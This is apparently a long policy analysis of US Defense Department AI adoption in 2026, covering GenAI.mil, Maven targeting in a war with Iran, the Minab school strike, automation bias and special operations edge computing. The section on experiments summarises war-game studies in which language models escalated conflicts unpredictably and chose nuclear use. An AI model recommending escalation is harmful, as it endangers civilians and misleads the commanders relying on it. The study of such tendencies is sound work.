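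The comparison works for employee conduct, since someone can type a secret into a search engine as easily as into a chatbot, and much the same rules, logs and penalties can deal with both. It works much less well for accuracy, which Patt had asked about. A browser retrieves a page that somebody else wrote. The reader can see who published it and when, and other people have read it and may have corrected it. A model writes new text for one user, so nobody has checked it before, and a false sentence looks just like a true one. Network administrators can block an unreliable website, but they can't block a model's false statements in advance.

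Retrieval helps, because a citation gives the reader something to look up, but the model can still misread a good source. The Air Force Personnel Center pointed out that with three models on the portal, staff could get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing answers should catch some of the mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that all three pick up from the same faulty web page or outdated regulation.

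Someone who knows the subject has to check an AI-generated draft, which reduces the time saved. In Michael's example, an employee who spends 200 hours on a report learns the material and can defend it before a committee. One who spends five hours has a draft but knows much less about what might be wrong with it. Whether the other 195 hours are a saving depends on how much of that knowledge the department needed.

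Training is the department's main safeguard here, but it was limited. Fifty thousand people are about one in thirty of the 1.5 million users Michael claimed, and an hour is barely enough to show someone how to write a request and change the settings. Other training was available. In July, for instance, an Air Force captain from the CDAO taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents. The waiting list supports Michael's claim that people "want to learn how to do this stuff", but it also means the department gave people the tool and told them to use it before it could train them all.

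The National Security Agency's months of testing do not fill this gap, because a model can pass and still misquote a regulation. The testers look for ways to break into the system or out of it, the former official told Nextgov.

### Computing capacity

The department expects to run short of the computing power that AI models need to produce answers. DefenseScoop reported that it asked for close to $30 billion for the AI Arsenal programme in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. The money would go towards AI supercomputers and modern computing infrastructure. Michael was considering "combat compute commands" as a grander name for "data centers".

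Patt asked why the department could not rely on the commercial companies already building data centres. Michael answered that secret and top secret work needs an "air-gapped" cloud, which has no connection to outside systems and which only the department can use. If that is the main reason, AI Arsenal will probably matter less to GenAI.mil, which is currently unclassified, than to Mazol's plan to put the same kinds of models on the classified networks.

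When Michael spoke in June, part of the administration's $1.5 trillion defence request depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. A reporter told him that even some Republicans doubted the bill would pass. Michael named AI Arsenal first among the things at stake for his office. Without the reconciliation money, he said, the department "won't be able to buy as much and move as fast", and would have to give up some of its most sophisticated weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones. He also worried that local opposition to data centres would hold America back against China, which has plenty of electricity and builds where it likes.

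"AI is getting put into everything," Stanley, the head of the CDAO, told a conference in September, according to Harper. "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." He wanted staff to match the size of the model to the task, which reduces the computing needed for each answer. A small model can fill in a travel form, and using a frontier model instead wastes capacity that someone else may need.

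His advice is in tension with Hegseth's order to use AI every day. A department that measures success by the number of users gives staff no reason to ask whether a task needs the largest model, or AI at all. Agents could add to the demand for computing, since one that works through a task in ten steps may call the model ten times. Asking for a second and third opinion on every question could also add to it.

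### Recruits and clearances

The department also needs people who can build these systems and teach others to use them. Michael plans to recruit hundreds, according to the Department of War account of the Tampa panel, though Inside Unmanned Systems reported thousands.

A later announcement makes it somewhat more likely that the larger number covers the whole government. At the end of June the Pentagon began recruiting young technologists to serve for two years in a "War Force," according to *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026). If the department has its own scheme alongside the government-wide Tech Force, several hundred recruits for the Pentagon and several thousand for the government could both be correct.

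Either number is small beside the net loss of around 80,000 civilian staff. A few hundred good engineers can still make a difference to a shared portal, because each improvement reaches every user. They can do less for the thousands of offices that each need someone to work out where AI fits. It is also hard to judge how much the recruits add to the department's existing expertise. In an earlier review, GAO found that the department had not finished defining and identifying its AI workforce. GAO recommended that it set a timetable for doing so, and the department agreed only in part.

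New staff who will work on classified systems also need a security clearance, which requires a background investigation. Peter Tague, the investor on the Tampa panel, said his took two and a half years, which is longer than a War Force recruit's entire job would last. His case may be unusual, and a recent graduate with a short history should be quicker to investigate than a venture capitalist. But Michael and Tague both favoured moving people back and forth between companies and government, and that won't work if people spend most of their time in government waiting for a clearance.

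Michael told the panel that the department was reviewing clearances and accreditation, and called the layers of bureaucracy "somewhat wondrous". He thought a 90% cut was possible. That would have reduced Tague's wait to three months, short enough for a two-year post to make sense. Neither account of the panel gives a deadline or a method.

AI may be part of the method. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out the investigations, handles about 10,000 a day, and one of its officials said AI could "greatly streamline" the work, according to Air University. Michael can supply the agency with tools, but he does not oversee it, so he cannot order the cut himself.

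## AI in intelligence analysis and targeting

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for the intelligence and warfighting layers, and it helped US forces strike about 13,000 targets in Iran. A mistake in either layer can kill people, as one did on the first day of the war.

Maven is decision-support software, which gathers information, ranks options or suggests actions but leaves the decision to a person. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. The definition of decision support sets no minimum for how much thought the person must give each decision, so an officer who approves forty suggestions an hour without examining any of them is still using decision support.

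### From sensor data to a strike

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, draws on public demonstrations, unpublished company documents and a recent book to describe how the software works. Suppose a drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. The path from the video to an attack has eight steps:

1. *Collect*. Drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals supply the data. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, and it has added more since. Maven shows them together on one map. Before that, according to Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, people spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it.
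2. *Detect*. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search the video and draw a yellow box around the truck. An analyst confirms the label or corrects it.
3. *Rank*. Staff decide which possible targets matter most. A language model can answer their questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of earlier detections and help them to work out what the enemy intends.
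4. *Match a weapon*. An algorithm ranks the aircraft and missiles that could reach the truck by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer chooses one.
5. *Check for friendly forces and civilians*. The map also shows what the military knows about the positions of friendly troops and civilians. People have to judge whether the truck is a lawful target and how many bystanders an attack might kill.
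6. *Approve*. Somebody with the authority to do so orders the attack, in the same program.
7. *Strike*. A pilot, a drone crew or a missile battery carries out the order.
8. *Assess*. Drones or satellites film the result, and analysts judge what the weapon hit and whether to attack again.

Maven is used in every step except the strike itself. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

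Computer vision does most of the detecting. Language models are used mainly to help staff rank targets, compare plans and handle paperwork, such as working out which intelligence an ally may see. When the war began, the language model inside Maven was Claude, because Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks. By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its use to other suppliers, Michael said at the Hudson Institute. Claude is one part of Maven, as Defense One pointed out, though some accounts of the war treat it as the whole targeting system.

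Google was the first company to work on Project Maven. It pulled out after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest, Democracy Now! reported, and the data company Palantir took over. In September 2026 Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that more than 100,000 people were using the system, up from about 50,000 in January, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). He did not say who counted as a user. Maven has about one user for every seventeen people who have tried GenAI.mil, but far more depends on what Maven's users do with it.

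### Who makes the target list

Michael described a limited role for AI in targeting when Dan Patt asked him about it at Hudson. "Target lists are developed independently of AI," he said, by a "very sophisticated" group. AI then helps with timing and coordination. It can account for the weather and the positions of American and allied forces, so that commanders use fewer resources and avoid hitting friendly forces.

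Other officials have described a larger role. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons. The New York Times (2026) described an intermediate role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

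Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between fixed and moving targets. Analysts can build a file on a naval base over many years because it doesn't move. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, told Reuters that Central Command would have had a longstanding list of potential targets in Iran. Michael's description fits such a list well but fits a truck-mounted launcher badly, because someone has to find the truck on the day of a strike. The Pentagon started Project Maven to spot threats of that kind in real time.

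His description is also incomplete for the fixed targets. Someone still had to choose which of the several thousand listed sites to hit first. If Maven proposed the order, as the officials' account implies, then people made the list without AI but had AI's help in deciding which sites to bomb. Michael's statement that the lists were independent of AI could therefore be true and still mislead listeners about how the strikes came about.

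An audience member said that US forces used Claude about a thousand times on the first day of the war. No official appears to have published such a count. The number probably began as a count of targets, since CSIS reported that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* then stated that Claude, as part of Maven, "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one", which credits the language model with nearly the whole system's output. That count of targets could easily have been mistaken for a count of uses. The real number of requests to Claude could be far higher or lower, because one request can cover hundreds of targets and an analyst can ask ten questions about a single building.

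### Years of progress in two months

Speaking in Tampa about Operation Epic Fury, Michael said, "We compressed years' worth of advancement into two months," and that he expected similar gains to follow, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. He gave no baseline, so it is unclear what would otherwise have taken years. He could have meant how many people use the software, how quickly staff can add to it, or how good the underlying technology is.

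The number of Maven users did not grow unusually fast. It rose about two-and-a-half-fold in eight months, from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026, then roughly doubled to more than 100,000 in the eight months to September. Palantir claims that the user base had already been doubling every six months for more than two years. At that rate, it would have grown from 50,000 in January to about 126,000 by September, even without a war.

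Stanley told Congress in May that the number of users had grown four-fold and the data the AI processed each day eight-fold. He put the total number of users at over 50,000, the same number Mazol later gave for January, so the whole user base cannot have quadrupled since the start of the year. The four-fold increase may refer only to Central Command, where a war would bring in more users.

The evidence is better for faster development. At Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, leaders seated data scientists beside the operations staff for the first time. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the data scientists built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. They had to produce a working version of each tool within 24 hours, then improve it based on user feedback. One app searched incoming State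 Department cables for anything that might affect transport, such as a country closing its airspace. Another gave the commander a summary of the past day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that had occupied four or five people for hours. Only some of the prototypes were still in use by November, but a peacetime office could easily have taken months to decide whether to build even one. Stanley also said that Maven's team had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.

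Most of the underlying technology predated the war. The best-known result comes from exercises the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Michael's claim is therefore believable as a description of how quickly a few commands adapted their software and working habits, but it is unproven for military AI in general.

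### The argument that AI shortens wars

Michael's case for AI in combat is that faster and more precise attacks shorten wars and so protect American troops. It needs four premises:

1. AI lets commanders decide faster.
2. The faster decisions are no less accurate.
3. Faster and more precise strikes shorten wars.
4. Shorter wars protect soldiers.

The first premise is well supported, although officials have been careless with the numbers. Stanley wrote that Maven had compressed targeting "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he wrote that it had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting "from weeks to hours". Going from one day to one second would be an 86,400-fold gain, and from one week to one hour a 168-fold gain. He may have been measuring different things, perhaps the handling of a single target and the coordination of a whole day's strikes, but he did not explain. CSIS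 gives smaller estimates, calling the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven and citing an anonymous official's view that language models make targeting a further five times faster.

None of these figures comes with a published method, but they all suggest that the software saves work, and the 18th Airborne Corps result is hard to explain unless it saves a great deal. The gain comes mostly from collecting data, finding objects and matching weapons, since software does not make people read faster. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. This does not mean that anyone approved a strike in 86 seconds, because many teams work at once and can review fixed sites long before a war. But as the software produces more targets, reviewers have less time for each one unless commanders add reviewers at the same rate.

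### Whether faster decisions are as accurate

A strike can be accurate in three senses: the software labels an object correctly, the weapon lands where its crew aimed it, and the target is what the attackers believe it is. AI has improved some of these kinds of accuracy more than others.

On labelling, Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can sift through large amounts of data faster "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". The only public figures are less favourable. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and under 30% in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. A Ukrainian drone developer, Matviyuk, told the same reporter that automatic targeting catches "less than half" of targets because the enemy camouflages them. Computer vision has improved since 2024, so the 60%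 figure is probably out of date, but the department has not published a newer one. A less accurate model can still help a good analyst if it searches footage that nobody would otherwise have watched.

The strike on a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, is the clearest evidence that very precise weapons are not enough, because the attackers hit the building they meant to hit but were wrong about what it was. On the morning of 28 February, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a pharmacy beside it. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, and wounded at least 95, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm. Some earlier reports put the death toll at 175. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, although US officials have told reporters that its forces carried out the attack. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate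 Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) concluded that highly accurate guided weapons hit the school and that none had gone astray.

### Whether AI had a part in the Minab strike

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US databases still listed the site as a Guard facility. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that satellite images had for years shown new walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed, they said, but nobody entered the change in the military's main targeting database. The Los Angeles Times also reported that investigators had found a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not exchange data, according to The Decoder.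 Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* showed that the school had had its own website for years.

People made these mistakes, and some commentators concluded that AI was not to blame. Sources told Semafor that the fault lay with humans working from outdated information (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Unless reviewers compared new satellite photos with old ones, they had little reason to doubt that the site was military. US forces could clearly make errors of this kind before they had language models. The legal scholar Crootof (2026) compared the Minab strike with two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians after US forces misidentified them.

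In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. Officials blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, as well as the outdated intelligence and wrong classification. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so these accounts rest on what officials have told reporters.

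These accounts are compatible. A program that works as designed will recommend striking a school if its database lists the school as a naval base, and a person who trusts the same database will approve the strike. AI almost certainly did not create the original error, but it probably made the error harder to catch if Bloomberg's sources are right about the compressed timelines. Some analysts already knew that the site had changed, so a slower review would have had a fair chance of reaching one of them. It might also have failed, as slower reviews did in Afghanistan.

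AI might also have prevented the strike, because software is better than tired people at repetitive work such as comparing old and new photographs of several thousand sites. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). AI can therefore make targeting more or less accurate, depending on whether commanders use the time it saves to check more carefully or to strike more often.

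Unless the error rate falls, more strikes mean more mistakes. If one target in a hundred is wrong, 1,300 strikes will include 13 mistakes and 13,000 will include 130. A force that attacks ten times as many targets would have to cut its error rate by 90 percent to keep the number of mistakes the same. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say what the error rate in Iran was. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on civilian harm, as saying that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". In his experience, civilian deaths often came from unquestioned assumptions, and AI that merely copies existing military practice can speed up that kind of error.

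### Experiments on over-trust and escalation

Michael said at Hudson that the United States uses AI to enhance human judgement, while China might use it to replace commanders it does not trust. That reassurance depends on people being willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had only their instruments, which were always right, and others also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it. Their position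 was a little like that of a reviewer who sees a recommended target on the screen and could look up a newer photograph, though the students were not trained officers and no lives depended on the result.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task, identifying aircraft. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make over-trust worse by moving people from the first group into the second. Longer training that includes examples of the system's failures would be safer.

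War games test a different danger, that a model will recommend a more aggressive course than a person would choose:

- Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), had five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, in three scenarios. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.
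- Max Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose.
- Kenneth Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games.

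Payne's result suggests that the problem did not disappear as models improved. But in these games a researcher tells a model to act as a national leader and offers it nuclear weapons from a menu, and the model's choices can depend heavily on how the researcher writes the rules. The studies therefore have little bearing on whether Maven can match a missile to a truck. They are more relevant to Agent Network, the pace-setting project whose agents are meant to help commanders plan whole campaigns. A planner who asks a model for options may get a list that favours force, and automation bias makes the planner less likely to notice.

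### Whether faster strikes shorten wars

The third premise is the weakest. US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day, but the war had not ended by 4 December, more than nine months after the first strikes. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable, that tankers were still coming under attack, and that the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported that two major rounds of diplomacy had produced only temporary pauses in the fighting by August.

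The Americans stalled despite the speed of their targeting. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Washington that his list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cited. Faster targeting had brought the United States to the end of its list sooner, but Iran kept fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argued that targeting software finds things to strike but does not assess whether striking them will achieve the aim of the war.

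One war isn't enough to show whether AI shortens wars, because nobody knows how long this one would have lasted without it, and it might have gone worse. Speed probably shortens a campaign with a narrow military aim, such as destroying a known set of missile launchers before they can fire. It helps much less when the aim is to make a government give in, because the government decides when to do so. The United States had far more firepower than its opponents in Korea and Vietnam too, and both wars lasted years.

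Stanley has partly moved away from the idea of a short war. Harper reported that he told the September conference the department had underestimated how long wars would last. "We're really good at that," he said of tactical uses of AI, but he was not sure that supply chains could sustain a pace of 13,000 strikes in 38 days for "months, years". He is now using data to prepare for fights of 90, 120 and 180 days. Faster strikes use up weapons faster, so AI could leave an army short of missiles in the kind of long war that Michael hopes to avoid.

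The fourth premise is mostly sound. A short war usually kills fewer soldiers than a long one of the same intensity. AI may also protect troops regardless of the war's length. Michael's example of avoiding strikes on friendly forces is a good one, and a targeting team of 20 puts far fewer people within range of enemy missiles than a team of 2,000. But each day of a faster campaign can be more dangerous, because pilots fly more missions. Iran was still striking at US forces in the region in late November. Stanley told Congress that Iran had also fired drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. The computers behind military AI have therefore become targets themselves.

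The premise also leaves out civilians. A war can be short and safe for the side with better software and still kill many civilians, as happened in Minab on the first morning. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

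## What special operations units use and what they lack

Michael cited GenAI.mil's user count to an audience that the portal often cannot serve. It depends on a government computer, a working network and a distant data centre, and a special operations team on a mission may not have access to any of them. Eight days before the panel, four commanders of special operations troops told a Senate subcommittee how they use AI (hearing transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). Their answers support Michael's account of fast adoption at headquarters and air bases, but give little evidence of it among teams in the field.

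### Why a team in the field is different

A team may have a dozen members or fewer, so it can't spare anyone to look after software. Its members carry all their equipment, including batteries, when they travel on foot.

The team's radio link may be slow, or an enemy may jam it by flooding the frequency with noise. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned in September that US formations must expect to be "jammed across the spectrum, and tracked in real time", as Harper (2026) reported in *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*. Tracking is a problem even when the link works, because a radio signal can give away a team's position. Soldiers must transmit to query a model in a distant data centre, so they may sensibly decide not to use it.

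Training time is also short. Major General Peter Huntley, who leads the Marine Corps' special operations command, told the senators that his troops must still shoot, move, communicate and treat the wounded, and now must also learn to use drones and AI. About one in six of his authorised positions was empty, mostly in specialities such as intelligence and communications. Units would probably ask people in those specialities to run their AI tools.

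### What they use now

At SOF Week, Rob McClintock, who manages SOCOM's intelligence software programmes, said special operations units already use generative AI "heavily" to allocate resources and deploy forces, and are "delving" into tactical uses (Defense One, *Smaller, easier, smarter*, 2026). He gave no numbers. Deciding which units and aircraft to send where is mostly staff work that people can do at a headquarters with a good network.

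At the Senate hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin asked the four commanders how they were using AI in war now, not "as a future thing". They described seven uses:

| Command | Use of AI | Stage in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Predicting which helicopter parts need maintenance | In use for several years |
| Army | Screening out irrelevant surveillance material | Planned |
| Air Force | Passing threat warnings to aircrews | In use |
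| Air Force | Processing and sharing drone video | In use |
| Marine Corps | Combining data from many sensors on one screen | In exercises; "not there yet" |
| Navy | Mapping links between people who may be targets | Showing "some benefits" |
| Navy | Finding what its own troops reveal online | A possibility |

Four of the seven were in use to some degree, and none of those four seems to require soldiers to carry a computer in a rucksack. The Army's largest use, helicopter maintenance, is done mostly in hangars.

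The Navy's mapping of personal links carries the most obvious risk to civilians, because a link does not show what a person does now. *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'* (White and Schogol, 2026) cites a Los Angeles Times report on an Israeli system that tracked a 62-year-old man in Lebanon. He had once fought for Hezbollah but by then had an administrative job in the rebuilding of a village. A drone strike overseen by human operators killed him outside his family home.

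### The tool that warned aircraft over Iran

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told the senators about a small team he had put together. On the first day of the war, he said, the team realised that Iran's defences endangered American aircraft, including MQ-9 Reapers, large armed drones that crews fly from the ground. Top secret intelligence could help crews avoid the threats, but people needed 20 to 30 minutes to deliver it. The team automated the job with what Conley called "AI bots", which downgrade the information from top secret to secret and send it to the cockpit or ground station two to three seconds after the threat is detected. People supervise the process but no longer handle every message.

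Conley did not name the tool or say which models it uses. The Air Force Times article *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026) reported that "nine crew members" had used the bots, but the transcript has "an MQ-9 crew", so "nine" is almost certainly a mishearing of "MQ-9".

"We have data that indicates that we have saved a lot of aircraft," Conley said of the previous 60 days. He did not present the data or say how many aircraft. The claim is plausible, because a Reaper flying at 200 miles an hour covers about 300 yards in three seconds but 67 to 100 miles in the 20 to 30 minutes an old-style warning took, and it could easily pass over a missile launcher before that warning arrived.

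Reaper losses were still heavy. Air Force Times put them at about 24 by mid-May. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) cites a report of at least 45 by mid-August, out of 81 US aircraft of all types lost or damaged by October. At the height of the air war, Reapers flew only about a dozen patrols over Iran at a time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*.

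These figures do not refute Conley, because they cover all American Reapers, including any whose crews never received the warnings, and nobody knows how many Iran would have shot down without the tool. But they do make it important to see his data. A Reaper that turns away from a launcher might have survived anyway, so counting every turn as a saved aircraft would exaggerate the benefit. A fairer test would compare losses per flight hour on similar routes, with and without the warnings. The tool probably saved some aircraft, but the claim that it saved "a lot" is unproven.

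The tool also depends on working communications links. A Reaper crew works from a ground station, in conditions very different from those of a foot patrol whose communications are jammed. Automatic downgrading could also expose the source of the intelligence by leaving in too much detail, or make the warning useless by removing too much.

### Raven Sentry

Special operators were using AI in war well before Michael joined the department. In 2020 the special operations task force in Afghanistan deployed Raven Sentry, which predicted insurgent attacks near the end of the war. White and Schogol report that people called the innovation office behind it "the nerd locker". The system used satellite images, news reports, social media and other open sources.

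Predictions of this kind are hard to grade. A system that issued a warning every day would catch every attack but be useless, so false alarms matter as much as missed attacks. But a correct warning can look like a false alarm if the defenders reacted to it and the insurgents called off the attack.

Raven Sentry and the Army's maintenance software both predate GenAI.mil by years, so some of the AI that special operators have found most useful did not come from the department's recent push to add users.

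### Running a model without a data centre

Computing at the "edge" means running software on or near the device that collects the data, instead of sending it to a distant data centre. The computer might be a handheld device, a server in a vehicle or a small cluster at a nearby base. The Marine Corps is looking at powerful new servers the size of carry-on luggage, according to SIGNAL Media, a defence electronics publication. A server that size fits easily in a boat or truck but would be awkward to carry on foot.

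The main constraint is memory. A model consists largely of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and the device normally has to hold all of them in memory while the model runs. The memory needed for them is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each needs 16 gigabytes of memory (8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bits per byte). At 4 bits each, the same model needs 4 gigabytes, which a good phone can hold. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 gigabytes even at 4 bits, more than most laptops have. The device also needs some memory for the conversation.

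Storing parameters in fewer bits means rounding them. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, and four bits only 16. Rounding to eight bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly, but the loss tends to grow at four bits and below. Using a model with fewer parameters also saves memory, but it generally stores fewer facts and performs worse on unfamiliar problems. It can still match a much larger model on one narrow job, such as recognising vehicles.

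Smaller models also use less power, because the computer reads most of a model's parameters from memory for roughly every word it writes. A device that draws 50 watts needs about 2.5 kilograms of lithium-ion battery to run for ten hours, assuming a typical 200 watt-hours per kilogram. A team on a week-long mission would have to carry several times that, find a way to recharge, or use the model sparingly.

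Bala Selvam, the chief technology officer of Special Operations Command Pacific, has been working on this problem since early 2025. He found that people with excellent networks had designed most of the military's data systems, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026). In the Pacific, the regional headquarters in Hawaii was 9,000 miles from its second-largest data centre. Slow satellite links, outages and detours through Tampa or Washington disrupt written answers far more than distance alone, since light in a fibre-optic cable covers 9,000 miles in under a tenth of a second.

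Selvam and Joshua Hobgood, who sells AI services to militaries for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, planned small computing clusters that would each serve a battalion of a few thousand troops, instead of larger ones for divisions of 20,000 or more. They at first assumed that troops would stay connected until a conflict began and that most of the AI would run in the cloud. Such a system could fail once fighting started, when troops would need it most. Over the next few months, they concluded that smaller models could do more of the work locally. They may well be right, but AWS has a commercial interest in the project, and neither man gave accuracy figures.

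### What they asked for

At SOF Week, SOCOM officials asked industry for AI that works without a network connection. They wanted language models that need less computing power and less instruction, and tools that operators can direct by voice or gesture. They were also looking into agents that can plan, revise and carry out a strategy, Defense One reported.

Some of these requests conflict. An early mistake by an agent can spoil every later step. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a ten-step task without an error about 90% of the time, but at 95% per step, that drops to about 60%. A model small enough to run on hardware an operator can carry will often be less reliable, so an agent that fits in a rucksack is probably the hardest item on SOCOM's list to supply.

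Melissa Johnson, who runs SOCOM's purchasing, expected smaller companies to provide solutions, because the biggest AI firms don't build products for such narrow needs. In October SOCOM signed an agreement worth up to $7.5 million to try out Omega, planning software from Smack Technologies, a start-up founded by Marine special operations veterans. DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Andy Markoff, on how Omega works. The software runs many small models on local computers, which keep planning when communications drop and send their results when a link returns. It also uses older planning algorithms that always produce the same plan from the same inputs, so staff can trace the reasoning. This design closely fits what SOCOM asked for, but the description comes from the seller, and the agreement is for a prototype.

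At the Senate hearing, the commanders asked Congress for changes in how they buy, fix and train with technology:

- *The right to repair.* Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who leads the Army's special operations command, wanted operators to be free to "tinker" with a drone that fails. At present only the manufacturer can change its proprietary software.
- *Access for small suppliers.* Conley said that large contractors control the software in aircraft mission computers and sometimes out-muscle small firms that could add new functions quickly.
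- *Faster money.* Conley said that an unplanned purchase has to come out of the current year's budget, and that steady funding takes another two or three years to arrive. A cheap weapon may be out of date within months.
- *Training ranges closer to home.* Huntley has to send his marines to the western desert to practise with drones, electronic warfare and other new tools together.

Michael's Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's own rules, but it can't rewrite a signed contract or change when Congress approves money. SOCOM can already run experiments quickly through SOFWERX, an innovation hub that Senator Joni Ernst said had produced 1,600 agreements worth $460 million since 2015. The agreements average about $290,000 each, enough for a prototype but not for a fleet, and Conley said projects often got stuck moving from one to the other.

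Admiral Bradley said at SOF Week that SOCOM tests its AI tools before it deploys them. An operator who uses the right to repair to change software in the field is running a version that nobody has tested, so SOCOM would need a fast way to check such changes.

Ferguson also said that in five weeks of war with Iran, "we probably made about two years of progress," a claim very like the one Michael made in Tampa eight days later. He credited a lack of restrictions on how troops could use their systems and where they could train with them overseas. If he is right, the department could make some of the same progress in peacetime by relaxing those restrictions.

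### How far the user count applies to them

Michael's figure of 1.5 million GenAI.mil users gives almost no indication of how widely special operators use AI, because SOCOM is a small part of the department. By Slotkin's count, it has about 72,000 people, or 2.4% of a workforce of 3 million. Even if all of them had tried GenAI.mil, they would make up less than 5% of its users, and the total could have reached 1.5 million without any of them.

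Special operations personnel probably use AI a lot for office work. SOCOM has large staffs in Tampa and elsewhere, and Conley's command alone has two air bases to administer. McClintock's word "heavily" is consistent with that kind of use.

The number of GenAI.mil users is an even worse measure of AI's value in combat. A Reaper crew that receives a warning, or a mechanic who replaces a part based on a computer's recommendation, may never open GenAI.mil. Conley's small team would add only a few users, even if its tool protected dozens of aircraft.

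Selvam used a stricter test in the Pacific. Commanders kept telling him they used "the AI" without saying what for. He took away his staff's computers, wrote their tasks on whiteboards, and gave back one tool at a time as people explained what they needed it to do. He said the exercise nearly got him fired. He also said that people who could not name the task were "not using AI," according to Defense One.

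For teams in the field, the equivalent measures would be how many have a tool that works without a network connection and how often it gives the right answer in an exercise with jamming. SOCOM does not appear to have published either number.

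## The Drone Dominance Program

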